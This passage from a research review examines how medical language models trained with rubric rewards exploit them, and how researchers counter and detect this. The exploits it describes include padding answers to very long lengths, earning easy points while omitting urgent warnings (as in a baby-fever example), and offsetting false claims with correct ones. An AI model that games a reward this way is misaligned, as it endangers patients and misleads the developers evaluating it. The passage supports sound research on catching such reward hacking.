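Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness. To stay within a limit, the model may cut an important warning and keep the padding. Answers after ordinary training were about four times as long as the original model's, so even the shortened ones were more than twice as long. The test therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from much stricter limits.

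*ConRub-Med* also penalises long answers, but in every version it compares, so the penalty's own effect is unknown.

A penalty for moving away from the original model did not solve the problem either, because when it was strong enough to restore appropriateness, the model learned very little from the rubrics.

### Criteria that must all be met

An ordinary rubric reward lets a model make up for leaving out a decision by earning easier points. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained this way wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

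Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for asking the baby's age, 5 for stating that a fever in a very young baby needs urgent care, and 2 for advice on fluids. An answer that omits only the urgent care earns 5 of 10 points. If the first two criteria form a group that counts only when both are met, the answer earns just 2 points. A failure clause can also cancel the group's points if the urgent advice is buried under other material. (The points are invented.)

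To test this idea before training, the researchers edited the original model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Merely naming a relevant item raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the grouped reward with failure clauses. Adding a needless, risky test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points and lowered the grouped one by 5.8. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the ordinary reward by only 0.9 points and the grouped one by 2.2, so even the grouped reward only weakly penalizes leaving out the most important advice.

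This may help explain why appropriateness remained 17 points below the original model's. Points from different groups still add up, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Fine-tuning the model on RubricHub's example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage of about 35, but lowered MedQA accuracy from 65.2% to 59.5%. It improved appropriateness more than training with any of the rewards did, whereas the imitation experiment by Lyu and colleagues failed.

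### Penalising false claims and combining models

*ConRub-Med* penalizes false claims by scoring each criterion 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for incorrect content. This raised the HealthBench Hard score to 36.4, from 32.7 with yes-or-no scoring.

The penalty reduces the reward for guessing, but correct statements can still offset a false one. With three criteria, an answer with two correct statements and one false claim averages (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. An answer with one correct statement and nothing on the other two criteria gets the same score, although the first could be far more dangerous. Two general criteria cover factual correctness and appropriateness, but the penalty works only if the judge detects the mistake.

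To depend less on any one model, the same project has three models write criteria separately, and another model keeps only the criteria that all three support. With yes-or-no scoring, these shared criteria produced a HealthBench Hard score of 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for criteria from a single model. In a small sample of 17 questions, two experts also found more of the shared criteria clinically relevant. Requiring agreement can remove mistakes that only one model makes, but it keeps mistakes that all three make and discards useful criteria that only one thought of.

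A single Qwen model still judged every answer. When all eight answers to a question received the same reward, the model compared them in pairs, and training reinforced the winner if the model picked it in both orders. This affected 90 groups of answers, about 0.6% of the total, yet accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 44.4% to 74.7%. Such a large effect from so few groups is surprising, and each version had only one training run, so the difference may be partly chance. The medical average rose by 0.25 points.

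None of these experiments isolates the benefit of combining several verifiers' scores in the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites general research in which combining reward models reduced but did not eliminate exploitation. Several verifiers may still accept the same partial answer or miss the same omission.

### Looking for exploits that nobody anticipated

Fixes so far target behaviour that researchers had already noticed or could predict. Finding a new exploit requires evidence from outside the training reward.

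Separate physicians' criteria can give an early warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the ordinary rubric training and tracked appropriateness, which fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer could have stopped there and read the answers to find out why. But separate criteria can also miss important mistakes, and developers who repeatedly adjust training to improve a test score make that test less independent.

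Judges without a rubric can detect problems outside any list of criteria, but they may disagree. One judge preferred the original model to the one trained with the ordinary reward in 66% of comparisons, and another in 94%. Editing answers before training is another useful check, though it reveals only weaknesses that researchers think to test.

When researchers find an exploit, they could update the rubric and continue training. Baichuan's generator already writes new criteria as a simulated consultation develops, but in response to what the patient says rather than to exploits. None of the groups measured whether adding criteria for newly found exploits improves the final model. A new criterion might stop one exploit, but the model might learn another as training continues.

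Clinicians could look for unexpected problems by grading new answers at several points in training without seeing the reward. None of the studies fully did this. Lin and colleagues had clinicians compare answers from before and after training, Hua and colleagues had an expert grade a small set of finished results, and the experts in *ConRub-Med* rated criteria instead of the trained model's answers.

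Regular expert grading need not take much time. If two clinicians each read 100 answers at two minutes per answer, one round takes less than seven hours of their combined time. But a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing an exploit that occurs in 1% of answers. Clinicians who read answers one by one can also miss a pattern. A rare disease at the end of one list of diagnoses may look like careful thinking, and only a comparison of many lists would show that the model adds it to every case.
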